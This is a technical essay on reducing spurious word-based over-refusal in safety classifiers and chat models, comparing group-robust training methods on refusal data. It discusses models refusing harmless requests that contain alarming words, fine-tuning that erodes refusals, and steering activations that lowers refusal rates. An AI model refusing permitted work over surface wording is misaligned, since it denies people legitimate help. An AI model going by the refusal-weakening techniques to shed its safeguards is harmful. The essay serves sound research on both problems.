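Balanced sampling is therefore the baseline that other methods need to outperform on the thousand requests. The exception on MultiNLI suggests that Group DRO might do better when the dataset is large and few examples contain the confound, which could be true of a chat model's training mixture. Adaptive weights may also help when nobody knows in advance which groups will be difficult. Adaptive sampling did outperform fixed sampling in Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, though the groups there were unrelated to wording.

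Balanced sampling and Group DRO can also rank models differently. The earlier rule that makes errors only in one small group, at a rate of 30%, has an error of 7.5% when all four groups count equally, compared with 10% for the meaning rule. Balanced sampling therefore favours the first rule, while Group DRO favours the meaning rule. Group DRO would win on worst-group error, the measure that nearly all of these studies report, even though most developers would probably prefer the model that balanced sampling favours.

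## Which group annotations each method needs

Balanced sampling, the baseline that other methods need to beat, and Group DRO both require a group annotation for every training example. Some alternatives need fewer annotations, and others need a different kind. The table assumes harm labels are available, because developers need them to decide whether the target reply should be a refusal or an answer.

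| Method | Needed for training | Group labels to choose settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, tuned for the worst group | Nothing more | Yes |
| Balanced sampling, subsampling, Group DRO | Group labels on all the training data | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels on a small held-out set that covers every group | Yes |
| Group DRO with estimated groups | Group labels on a small set, to train a classifier that labels the rest | Yes (the same set can serve) |
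| Methods that infer proxy groups from a model's errors | Nothing more | Usually |
| IRM and V-REx | An environment label on every example | Yes, or data in which wording does not predict harm |
| Consistency training | Pairs of phrasings with the same meaning | Yes |
| Contrast pairs | Pairs that share wording and differ in harm | Yes |

### Choosing the settings

The last column hardly varies, even for methods designed to train without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model briefly, adds extra copies of the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on the result. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data, its worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% on the bird photographs and 81.1% on the faces. With settings chosen by average accuracy, it was 62.5% and 40.6%. Methods of this kind need early stopping or strong regularization,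 but choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularization.

Later methods also depend on group annotations. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes a way to retrain the last layer without group labels, but the method still needs annotated validation data for the best results. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to pick the final checkpoint of every method it compared, including those that train without group labels.

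The annotated set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 annotated bird photographs, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. A newer method, from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), reached 89.8% with about 60. It reached 89.3% with no group labels when the researchers chose its settings by average validation accuracy. The bird dataset makes tuning without group labels easier, because its creators placed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water in the validation images. A model that relies on the background therefore has a poor average. But Just Train Twice did badly on the same dataset when tuned for the average, so a balanced validation set may not be enough for every method.

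For refusals, a developer would have to draw about 1,000 more requests at random to find another 25 harmless ones with alarming wording. It is much quicker to run a word list over a large pool of requests that already have harm labels and read only the harmless ones it flags.

### What to label in a request

The harm label depends on a written policy. The annotators of one dataset described below marked "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" as completely harmful, but another policy might well allow it. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit in which labels from WildGuard's benchmark changed under a different policy. Many of the changes involved harmless prompts with sensitive words, so a change of policy can move requests into or out of one of the two small groups.

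The wording attributes are easier to define, because each describes a difference between two versions of the same request.

| Attribute | Two versions of a request | Simplest way to label it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | "Kill" or "stop" a frozen process | Word list |
| Framing | A direct question, or the same question from a character in a story | Model rater, with human checks |
| Politeness | With or without "could you please" | Word list |
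| Language or dialect | Standard or Jamaican English | Classifier, checked by speakers |
| Template | One sentence, or a known jailbreak format | Pattern matching |

A word list takes little effort to apply and always labels the same request the same way. It misses unlisted words and does not distinguish between senses of a word like "kill". The second weakness is useful here, because the wording attribute has to apply equally to killing a process and killing a neighbour. A person or a model asked whether a request sounds alarming would probably say yes more often when the request is harmful. The wording label would then partly duplicate the harm label, and the two small groups would shrink unnecessarily.

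Raters can avoid this by answering factual questions, such as whether the request contains a violent verb. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated facts from judgments in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They used a language model to compile 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and an embedding model to mark which ones were present in each text. Raters separately judged whether the text was harmful.

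A developer can also define an attribute by example. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues generated 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, and used them to label the backgrounds of the bird photographs. The labels had a precision of 76.3% and a recall of 83.9%, yet Group DRO trained on them reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.9% for true labels. The result depended heavily on the choice of examples. With pictures from a generic prompt that did not mention the forests and lakes typical of the dataset, worst-group accuracy was 53.1%, lower than the 62.6% for average-loss training. For requests, the equivalent would be 50 polite and 50 blunt sentences on any subject, but this seems to be untested.

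### How far raters agree about harm

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three people labelled each item in the test set of *WildGuard* (2024). Kappa was 0.72 for whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a response was harmful. If half of the prompts are harmful, two annotators with a kappa of 0.55 disagree on more than a fifth of them.

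Borderline prompts matter most for refusals. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students relabel WildGuardMix prompts that a set of classifiers was unsure about. The students worked from written definitions of the harm categories, and their kappa was again 0.55. Their labels contradicted the original ones for 27.5% of the prompts. They changed the label from harmless to harmful for 18.7% of the prompts written to disguise their purpose, compared with 7.0% of the rest. A guard trained on the new labels did slightly better than one trained on the old labels for the same prompts (average F1 of 0.811 against 0.800), so some of the original labels were probably wrong.

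Model raters also disagree with each other and with people. Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human raters was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Still, replacing a person with a model can change the number of harmful labels less than replacing one person with another. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 exchanges as harmful, a second person marked 103 of the same exchanges, and a model marked 163.

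Raters sometimes disagree because some of them misunderstand the task. Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked a model's safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, a mistake that clearer instructions can fix. Raters also disagree because the policy is vague, which rewriting the policy can fix, or because their values differ, in which case someone has to decide whose judgment the label should follow. A majority-vote label doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

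Even random labeling errors affect the small groups most. Suppose raters give the wrong harm label to a random 10% of the thousand requests, and the word list makes no errors.

| Group, as labelled | Requests | With the wrong harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 407.5 | 2.5 (1%) |
| Harmful, plain wording | 92.5 | 47.5 (51%) |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 67.5 | 45 (67%) |
| Harmless, plain wording | 432.5 | 5 (1%) |

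Two thirds of the alarmingly worded requests labelled harmless would really be harmful. Real labelling mistakes are not random, since few people would label a request for help with a murder as harmless. But even if raters mislabelled only 1% of requests, about 15% of this group would be harmful.

The two small groups also contain 92.5 of the 100 mistakes, so having a second person label those 160 requests would catch most of them. The students in the study by Ferrao and colleagues took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence describing the user's intent. At that pace, labeling the 160 requests would take about two and a half hours, compared with 16 hours for all 1,000.

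### Crossing several attributes

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Crossing the five attributes in the table of wording attributes with the harm label gives 2⁶ = 64 groups. A set of 1,000 requests would have about 16 per group, even if they were spread evenly.

Sixteen requests per group are too few to show which group is worst. The meaning rule has a true error rate of 10% in every group, but some groups will show more errors by chance. With 64 groups of 16, the probability that at least one group shows four or more errors (a rate of at least 25%) is about 99%. Group DRO would then shift weight to whichever groups had more errors by chance.

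The requests would also be spread unevenly across groups. If each attribute applied to a fifth of requests, independently of the others, a set of 1,000 would contain on average 0.16 harmful requests with all five attributes. A developer would need about 156,000 requests to expect 25 of them.

Merging attributes reduces the number of groups. The standard evaluation on CivilComments uses 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Group DRO expects every example to belong to exactly one group. *Just Train Twice* therefore trained group DRO on four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any identity, and measured accuracy on all 16. A developer could train on a few broad groups of requests and test each attribute separately. If there were five attributes and each applied to half of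 the requests, this would give 20 overlapping test groups of about 250 requests each. These tests would miss a failure confined to one combination of attributes, such as polite requests in a particular dialect.

Merging is also risky because alarming words tend to predict harm, while polite phrases tend to predict its absence. A group of requests with "any unusual wording" would therefore mix examples that follow the confound with examples that break it.

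### Groups that do not match the confound

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, show why such mixtures defeat Group DRO. Their example translates easily into requests. Suppose the groups are two sources of 500 requests each:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 250 harmful | 125 harmful, 125 harmless |
| Plain wording | 125 harmful, 125 harmless | 250 harmless |

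If source A has weight q and source B has weight 1 − q, the shares of harmful requests are

alarming wording: q + (1 − q)/2 = ½ + q/2

plain wording: q/2

The difference is one half for every q. Putting more weight on source B adds harmless requests with alarming wording, but it also adds plainly worded requests that are all harmless. Reweighting the two sources therefore cannot make wording uninformative about harm, but weighting each combination of wording and harm separately would.

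Zhou and colleagues tested this on three datasets. For the faces and MultiNLI, they built groups that conflict in much the same way. For tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, they used a more natural division, by dialect alone. The groups that matched the confound combined dialect with the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on matching groups.

| Data | Average loss | Group DRO, matching groups | Group DRO, mismatched groups | Group-conditional DRO, mismatched groups |
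|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40.1% | 88.2% | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 75.1% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.8% | 36.2% | 48.4% |

Group DRO did little or no better than average-loss training when the groups were mismatched. Balanced sampling also failed, falling to 26.1% on the tweets.

The result for tweets is a reason not to group requests by wording without the harm label. If the thousand requests were divided only into those with alarming wording and those with plain wording, the word rule's worst-group error would be 9.5% and the meaning rule's 10%, so Group DRO would favour the word rule.

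Zhou and colleagues propose group-conditional DRO, which also gives extra weight to the highest-loss examples within each group. This recovered much of the lost accuracy. But they chose the models using validation groups that did match the confound, so they still needed to know what the confound was.

### Uncertain membership

Some requests do not clearly belong to either wording group. "How do I take out a server?" could count as alarming or as ordinary technical language. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let such an example belong partly to both groups. If Q_g(x) is the estimated probability that example x belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples, the objective is

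minimize over θ: max over g of [ (1/ñ_g) · Σ Q_g(xᵢ) · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C/√ñ_g ]

If a classifier gives the server question a 60% probability of alarming wording, the question counts as 0.6 of a request in the group of harmless requests with alarming wording and 0.4 of a request in the group of harmless requests with plain wording. When every probability is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary Group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

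Ghosal and Li trained a classifier on a small annotated set to estimate group probabilities, then compared using those probabilities directly with rounding them to definite labels. Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 91.0% with the probabilities and 88.0% with the rounded labels. On the faces, it was 90.0% and 88.6%. The advantage remained when they used only 5% of the annotated validation images, about 60 for the birds (89.2% against 87.5%). When they trained the classifier a different way, the two versions tied on the faces.

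On CivilComments, the probabilistic version reached 73.6%, while Group DRO with fully annotated training data reached 69.1%. This is weaker evidence that the probabilities help, because balanced sampling with ordinary annotations reached 72.0% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues.

The method treats only the wording as uncertain, so it does not help when raters disagree about harm. If two of three raters call a request harmful, splitting it between the harmful and harmless groups would train the model both to refuse it and to answer it.

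### Empty groups

An empty group is a harder problem than a small or uncertain one. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) took three datasets, removed the training examples that broke the confound, and trained linear classifiers on fixed embeddings. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 18.6% with average-loss training and 18.7% with Group DRO. The figures were 43.2% and 38.9%, respectively, on the bird dataset, and 9.6% and 8.1% on the face dataset.

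For example, removing the 75 exceptions to the word rule from the thousand requests leaves 925. The word rule gets all of them right, and the meaning rule gets 92.5 wrong. Group DRO can reweight the two remaining groups, but the word rule's loss is zero in both, so its weighted loss is zero for any weights. The two missing groups have no examples, so they add no average loss to the maximum and no gradient, and better annotation cannot help. The same is true in the part of WildGuardMix where no harmful response contains a refusal.

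The missing information has to come from outside the training set. Păduraru and colleagues took it from the meaning of words. They listed concepts that occur in the data, had a language model discard those related to the labels, and kept the ones that the classifier had come to associate most strongly with one label. If w_k is the classifier's weight vector for label k and M(b) is the embedding of concept b, they penalized

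( w_k · M(b) − stop[average of w_j · M(b) over all labels j] )²

so that the concept would count equally towards every label. This raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 31.3%, compared with 19.1% when they penalized random concepts. The classifier was still wrong about more than two thirds of its worst group.

A guard treated this way would have to give "kill" the same weight for harmful and harmless requests, even though the word is often real evidence of harm. Writing the missing requests, as Xue and colleagues did with harmless remnants, lets the model keep using the word in context. The developer also already knows which group each new request is meant to fill.

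## Inferring the groups when no one has labelled them

A training set may contain exceptions to the word rule that nobody has marked. Several methods search for them using a model's own behaviour, then use the results in place of annotated groups in Group DRO or balanced sampling. All of these methods depend on an assumption about what that model has learned.

### The errors of a first model

The simplest approach assumes that the first model has learned the confound, so the examples it gets wrong are the exceptions. *Just Train Twice* calls these examples the error set and trains a second model on enlarged data that contains λ copies of each and one copy of every other example.

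If the first model follows the word rule on the thousand requests, its errors are exactly the 75 requests in the two small groups. In the enlarged data, which contains λ copies of each error, the word rule makes 75λ errors. The meaning rule gets 10% of all requests wrong, or 92.5 + 7.5λ. Two copies of each error are already enough to favour the meaning rule, which then makes 107.5 errors compared with 150 for the word rule.

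Real error sets are much less pure. The table shows how well they captured the worst group (the one where average-loss training did worst) in four datasets. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Worst group's share of the data | Its share of the error set | Part of it in the error set | Average loss | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
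| Faces | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Some of the other examples in the error set are useful too, because average-loss training usually does badly on more than one group. In the bird dataset, the error set also overrepresented water birds on water, which follow the confound but belong to the rarer label. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Replacing every example in the error set with another from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to depend more on the mixture of groups than on the individual examples.

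The error set was least selective on MultiNLI, where the worst group was only about twice as common in it as in the full data. MultiNLI also had the smallest gain in accuracy of the four datasets.

If the first model has memorized its training data, it makes no errors on that data to collect. According to *Echoes* (2023), an ordinary model's error rate on the exceptions in the face dataset is close to zero by the end of training. On the bird dataset, Just Train Twice worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes, but less well with fewer or more. A developer could reduce this problem by training the first model on half of the requests and collecting its errors on the other half, then swapping the halves and repeating the process.

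### Wrong labels in the error set

Wrong labels also produce errors. Suppose a random 5% of the thousand requests have the wrong harm label. The word rule now disagrees with the labels of 117.5 requests on average. Of these, 71.25 are the real exceptions the developer wanted, or about 61% of the error set, and 46.25 are ordinary requests with the wrong label.

| Error set, by given label and wording | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled |
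|---|---|---|
| Harmless, alarming wording | 23.75 | 22.5 (49%) |
| Harmful, plain wording | 47.5 | 23.75 (33%) |
| All | 71.25 (61%) | 46.25 (39%) |

Nearly half of the alarmingly worded requests labelled harmless are really harmful, and the second model trains on λ copies of each, paired with a helpful answer.

The wrong labels also narrow the range of safe values for λ. A reverse rule that answers every alarming request and refuses every plain one agrees with the labels on the whole error set and disagrees on everything else. With clean labels, this rule has a lower weighted error than the meaning rule only when λ is above 111. With 5% of the labels wrong, that threshold drops to 16. A real network would be unlikely to adopt the reverse rule outright, but a large λ pushes it toward that rule.

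In general, if a share s of the requests are exceptions and a share η of the labels are wrong at random, the real exceptions make up this share of the word rule's errors:

s(1 − η) / [ s(1 − η) + (1 − s)η ]

The share is one half when η equals s, so rarer exceptions require cleaner labels. In the earlier mixture of 100,000 requests, 750 were exceptions, and wrong labels on 1% of the data would outnumber them in the error set.

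Five per cent is optimistic for harm labels, since trained annotators can disagree on more than a fifth of prompts. They also tend to disagree on borderline requests, which a first model is likely to get wrong anyway. Some safety datasets keep these disagreements in their training data. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes that in BeaverTails, a widely used collection, the same question and answer appear three times, with labels from three workers. When the workers disagree, no classifier can match all three labels, so the error set always contains at least one copy.

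*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested error-based methods on data with deliberately corrupted labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset fell below that of average-loss training. Learning from Failure, which trains a biased model and a corrected one side by side, also fell below average-loss training on coloured digits. In a similar test in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), Learning from Failure's training collapsed after a few iterations and did not recover.

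Cleaning the labels automatically before looking for exceptions doesn't solve the problem. Ahn and Yun tried several cleaning algorithms, which removed nearly all the wrong labels but also many of the exceptions, because the algorithms flag any example that is hard to learn as possibly mislabelled.

Their alternative ignores the given label when it scores an example. They train a biased model mainly on examples that are easy to learn, then sample each example in proportion to the entropy of the model's prediction:

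H(x) = −Σ p(label | x) · log p(label | x)

Entropy is high when the model is unsure. A mislabelled murder request still looks like an ordinary murder request, so its entropy is low and the method rarely samples it. On coloured digits with 1% exceptions and 10% wrong labels, combining the method with a noise-tolerant loss raised accuracy on a balanced test from 39.2% to 91.8%.

For refusals, the method would work only if the first model uses something besides wording. A model that uses wording alone gives every alarming request the same probability of harm, so its prediction has the same entropy for the question about the frozen process as for a request for help with a murder. If those probabilities match the rates of harm in the thousand requests, the method would just sample plain requests about 1.5 times as often as alarming ones. A pretrained language model probably uses both the verb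 and its object, and its predictions might be less certain when the two conflict.

### Environments that violate invariance most

The first model can also supply environments for an invariance penalty. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), do this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reference model and freeze it.
2. Divide the examples between two environments so that the IRM penalty for the frozen model is as large as possible.
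3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" proves that if the reference model uses only the confound, one way to violate invariance as much as possible is to put the examples where confound and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. This would split the thousand requests into environments of 925 and 75. Alarming wording always means harm in the larger environment and never in the smaller, so the word rule misclassifies every request in the smaller one. Its worst-group error is therefore 100%, compared with 10% for the meaning rule, so Group DRO favours the meaning rule.

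On the bird photographs, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true annotations. On CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with true annotations. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster version of the second step, which amounted to splitting the comments by whether the reference model classified them correctly. The 67.0% is unimpressive because balancing the toxic and harmless labels, without inferring groups, reached 67.5% in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues.

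The method can do harm if the reference model has learned the right rule. Suppose the model follows the meaning rule, and the developer splits the requests by its errors. One environment contains the 900 requests it gets right, and the other the 100 it gets wrong. Because the meaning rule errs equally often in all four groups, exceptions to the word rule make up 7.5% of each environment.

| Rule | Error on the 900 | Error on the 100 | Worst-group error |
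|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Meaning rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Group DRO would now favour the word rule. Creager and colleagues saw the same reversal on coloured digits. They varied the share of wrong labels, which changed whether colour or shape was the better predictor and therefore which one the reference model learned. When the reference model relied on colour, EIIL matched or beat IRM with hand-made environments. When it relied on shape, the correct feature, average-loss training worked well and EIIL failed.

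Starting from a capable pretrained model makes the groups harder to infer, because the model may follow the meaning rule for most requests and the word rule for only a few. Its errors are then a mixture of shortcuts, hard cases and wrong labels. On the Waterbirds dataset, Creager and colleagues found that a partly trained reference model gave better environments than a fully trained one. They suspect that networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early in training.

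### Why pooled data cannot identify the confound

Refining these algorithms cannot remove their dependence on assumptions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that examples and labels alone do not determine which features are invariant, that is, which have the same relation to the label in every environment.

Their counterexample has two features, which could be the apparent purpose of a request and its wording. Two sources supply equal numbers of requests, but nobody has recorded which request came from which source. Two different accounts could explain the data:

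| | Purpose agrees with the harm label | Wording agrees with the harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is invariant | 75% in both sources | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Wording is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both sources |

After pooling, both accounts predict the same data. Purpose and wording both agree with the label in 63.75% of requests, only purpose in 11.25%, only wording in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled requests and labels must give the same answer under both accounts, so it is wrong under one of them. The paper proves more generally that whenever spurious features correlate with the label, some other process produces the same pooled data with different invariant features.

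Lin and colleagues tested this with two sets of coloured digits built from the two accounts. In one set, shape is invariant and colour is the confound, and in the other the roles are reversed. The table gives accuracy on test data where the confound usually points to the wrong label.

| Method | Colour is the confound | Shape is the confound |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
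| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL's success on the usual benchmark depended on the assumption that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Only the method given the environment labels did well on both datasets.

The missing information can be fairly easy to obtain. Lin and colleagues propose learning to divide the examples into environments as a function of any extra variable recorded with the data, such as a date or location. Refusal data often come with the name of the source dataset, the language, or an identifier for the annotator. Such a variable is useful only if the link between wording and harm differs across its values.

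The theorem is less of an obstacle when the developer already suspects a confound. A developer who knows that the word "kill" should not determine whether the model refuses has supplied the missing judgment and only needs to find the relevant examples. But the main reason to infer groups is to handle confounds nobody has thought of, and for those the theorem means the developer has to trust an assumption.

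### Clusters inside the network

A network that relies on a confound tends to group examples by that confound in its internal representations. One early method therefore clusters a first model's representations and uses the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses either such clusters or the first model's predictions as a stand-in for the confound, then changes how a second model represents the examples.

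For each example, called the anchor, the method draws positives with the same label but a different prediction, and negatives with a different label but the same prediction. If the first model follows the word rule and the anchor is the question about the frozen process, the positives are harmless requests that the first model answers, such as the one about boiling an egg. The negatives are harmful requests that it refuses, such as the one about killing a neighbour. With z as the second model's representation of the anchor, the contrastive loss averages

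−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ) ) ]

over the positives z⁺, where the sums run over all positives z⁺ and negatives z⁻ for the anchor, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss falls as the anchor moves towards the positives and away from the negatives. The second model also trains on the ordinary classification loss.

The negatives are a rough, automatic version of contrast pairs. They differ in harm but have the same predicted verdict. They need not share any particular words, so they are a weaker test than pairing "kill a process" with "kill a person".

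On the face dataset, Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Across four datasets, it came within 0.9 points of Group DRO trained with true group labels. Clusters worked better than predictions as a substitute for those labels.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss of the worst group with a given label can exceed the average loss for that label. One term shrinks as the representations of the groups move together. The other depends on group size:

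C · √(8 · log(m/δ) / n_g)

Here C is the largest possible loss, m is the number of groups with that label, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For the 25 harmless requests with alarming wording, with m = 2 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.09 · C. That is more than the largest possible loss, so the guarantee gives no information about a group this small.

Clustering a model's representations can reveal groups even when the model fits its training data perfectly and leaves no errors to infer them from. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) clusters the last hidden layer of a fully trained network, then uses the clusters to choose which connections to remove. A model trained only to recognize hair colour had also grouped the photographs by sex, age and beards. The method needs no group labels, even for validation, and it beat the other annotation-free methods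 on three image datasets.

Clusters of requests might follow topic rather than wording or harm, since the strongest differences among requests are probably in topic. An algorithm could separate weapons, drugs and cooking but leave questions about killing processes among other questions about computers. Balancing such clusters would balance topics, which may be useful in itself but wouldn't separate wording from harm.

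*Let Samples Speak* makes the condition for success explicit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average representation for each label and treat an example as an exception if it lies closer to the average for a different label. In their simplified model, the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability ρ and is B times as strong as the real one. The method separates the groups if

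(2ρ − 1)² · B⁴ > 1

Wording agrees with the harm label in 92.5% of the thousand requests, so B has to exceed about 1.08. If the model represents purpose as strongly as wording, the method finds no exceptions. Wrong labels also cause the usual problem, since a murder request labelled harmless will lie close to the harmful average. Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on image and text benchmarks was more than 20 points higher than with average-loss training.

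### Examples that later fine-tuning undoes

The closest case in safety training is *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which uses forgetting to infer the groups. It covers the case where a company trains a model to be safe and a customer then fine-tunes it on other data. Even harmless customer data can weaken refusals, and a few harmful examples can weaken them severely.

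Chen and colleagues first simulate the customer. They take a model that has already had safety training and fine-tune it on Alpaca, the set of generic instructions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. During this process they repeatedly test the model on the original safety prompts. For each prompt i they count

forgotten_i = number of checks t at which harmful(i, t) > harmful(i, 0)

where harmful(i, t) is 1 if the model's output at check t is harmful and 0 otherwise. Prompts with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group.

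Largely the same prompts were vulnerable whether the simulated customer's task was sentiment classification, news classification or mathematics. Groups computed on a Llama model also worked for training a Qwen model. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend partly on the prompts themselves and not just on the particular training run.

The company then repeats the safety training with the two groups. At each step, a sampler picks a group, and its probabilities shift towards the group with the higher loss, as in Group DRO. The loss itself includes a test of fragility:

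(1 − λ) · loss(θ) + λ · loss(θ + ε)

where ε is a small change to the parameters θ in the direction that raises the chosen group's loss. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over training, so the model first learns the safe replies and then learns to keep them when its parameters move.

The harmful score is the percentage of replies to unseen harmful instructions that a moderation model classifies as harmful, so lower is better. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset of film reviews, with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

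| Safety training | Harmful score | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 32.87 | 91.00% |
| Full method | 20.00 | 91.00% |
| Without groups | 26.42 | 90.08% |
| With 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 | 91.20% |
| Fixed importance sampling | 28.64 | 90.35% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 | 90.15% |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 | 91.20% |

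Without groups, the method achieved about half of its full improvement over ordinary training. Across four customer tasks, the average harmful score fell from 34.51 to 24.82, while the best competing method reached 31.28. The method used about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, not counting the simulation.

The fixed importance sampling that Chen and colleagues used as a comparison may not have balanced the groups. They describe setting each group's sampling probability to the inverse of its frequency. Taken literally, this draws the smaller group more often than the larger one, instead of drawing both equally often. This overcorrection could explain why fixed sampling did worse than using no groups. The experiment is good evidence that adaptive sampling beat this fixed scheme, but a developer would still want to see adaptive sampling compared with equal sampling.

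The test with swapped examples is also mild, because all the safety prompts are harmful and have safe target replies. The model therefore still learns the right response from an example in the wrong group. In an error set built from disputed harm labels, the misplaced examples also have the wrong target replies.

The groups in this study reflect how easily later training undoes a refusal, which may be unrelated to wording. They could be related if a model refuses some requests only because of one alarming word, since those refusals might be the first to disappear. A developer could check by comparing the counts for alarmingly and plainly worded requests, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this. The safety data contain no harmless requests and the study doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every question about killing computer processes would have scored just as well.

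### Words that push a model towards refusal

A developer can also look directly for the words that influence a model's refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, built a lexicon of these words from a model's internal activations. They appended harm words such as "bomb" and neutral words such as "garden" to the same 96 prompts and recorded the activations just before the reply began. The average difference between the activations for the harm and neutral versions gives a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations made eight open models refuse more, and subtracting it made them refuse less.

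The researchers then appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses, and scored each word by how far it moved the activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. Words for writing styles, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest and made refusals less likely. Words that the researchers had expected to reduce refusals, such as educational and professional terms, had almost no effect. A hand-made list would probably have missed the style words.

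The scores predict behaviour on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring word in harmless OR-Bench prompts with a milder synonym, the eight models' refusal rates fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. Replacing a word with a score near zero lowered them by 1 to 5 points. This is close to the counterfactual test for wording, although language models rather than people judged whether the meaning stayed the same.

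A developer could form proxy groups by giving each request the score of its highest-scoring word, splitting the requests at a threshold, and crossing that split with the harm label. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the scores to select training data, but nobody seems to have trained a model this way. The main advantage of the lexicon is that it reflects words that change the model's decision, whereas a count of words in harmful requests also includes words that the model ignores.

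The lexicon depends heavily on the prompts and model used to build it. Scoring the words on prompts that Qwen3.5-4B normally answers produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.32 with the original. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. Rankings from different models correlated at 0.29 to 0.81, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A developer should therefore build the lexicon from the model in training and rebuild it after a round of training changes the model's reactions.

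A high score also doesn't show that a word is merely a confound. In a quarter of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, the highest-scoring word, such as "self-harm", had no harmless-sounding synonym with the same meaning. Such words are evidence of what the request is about, so the scores are better suited to forming groups than to penalizing words.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* already uses a much cruder lexicon, consisting of the words "kill" and "suicide". It searches for them in data labelled suicidal, which it treats as unsafe, and discards some of the matching examples so that its guard does not rely too much on those words. This amounts to subsampling one group identified by two keywords.

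### Difficulty measured during training

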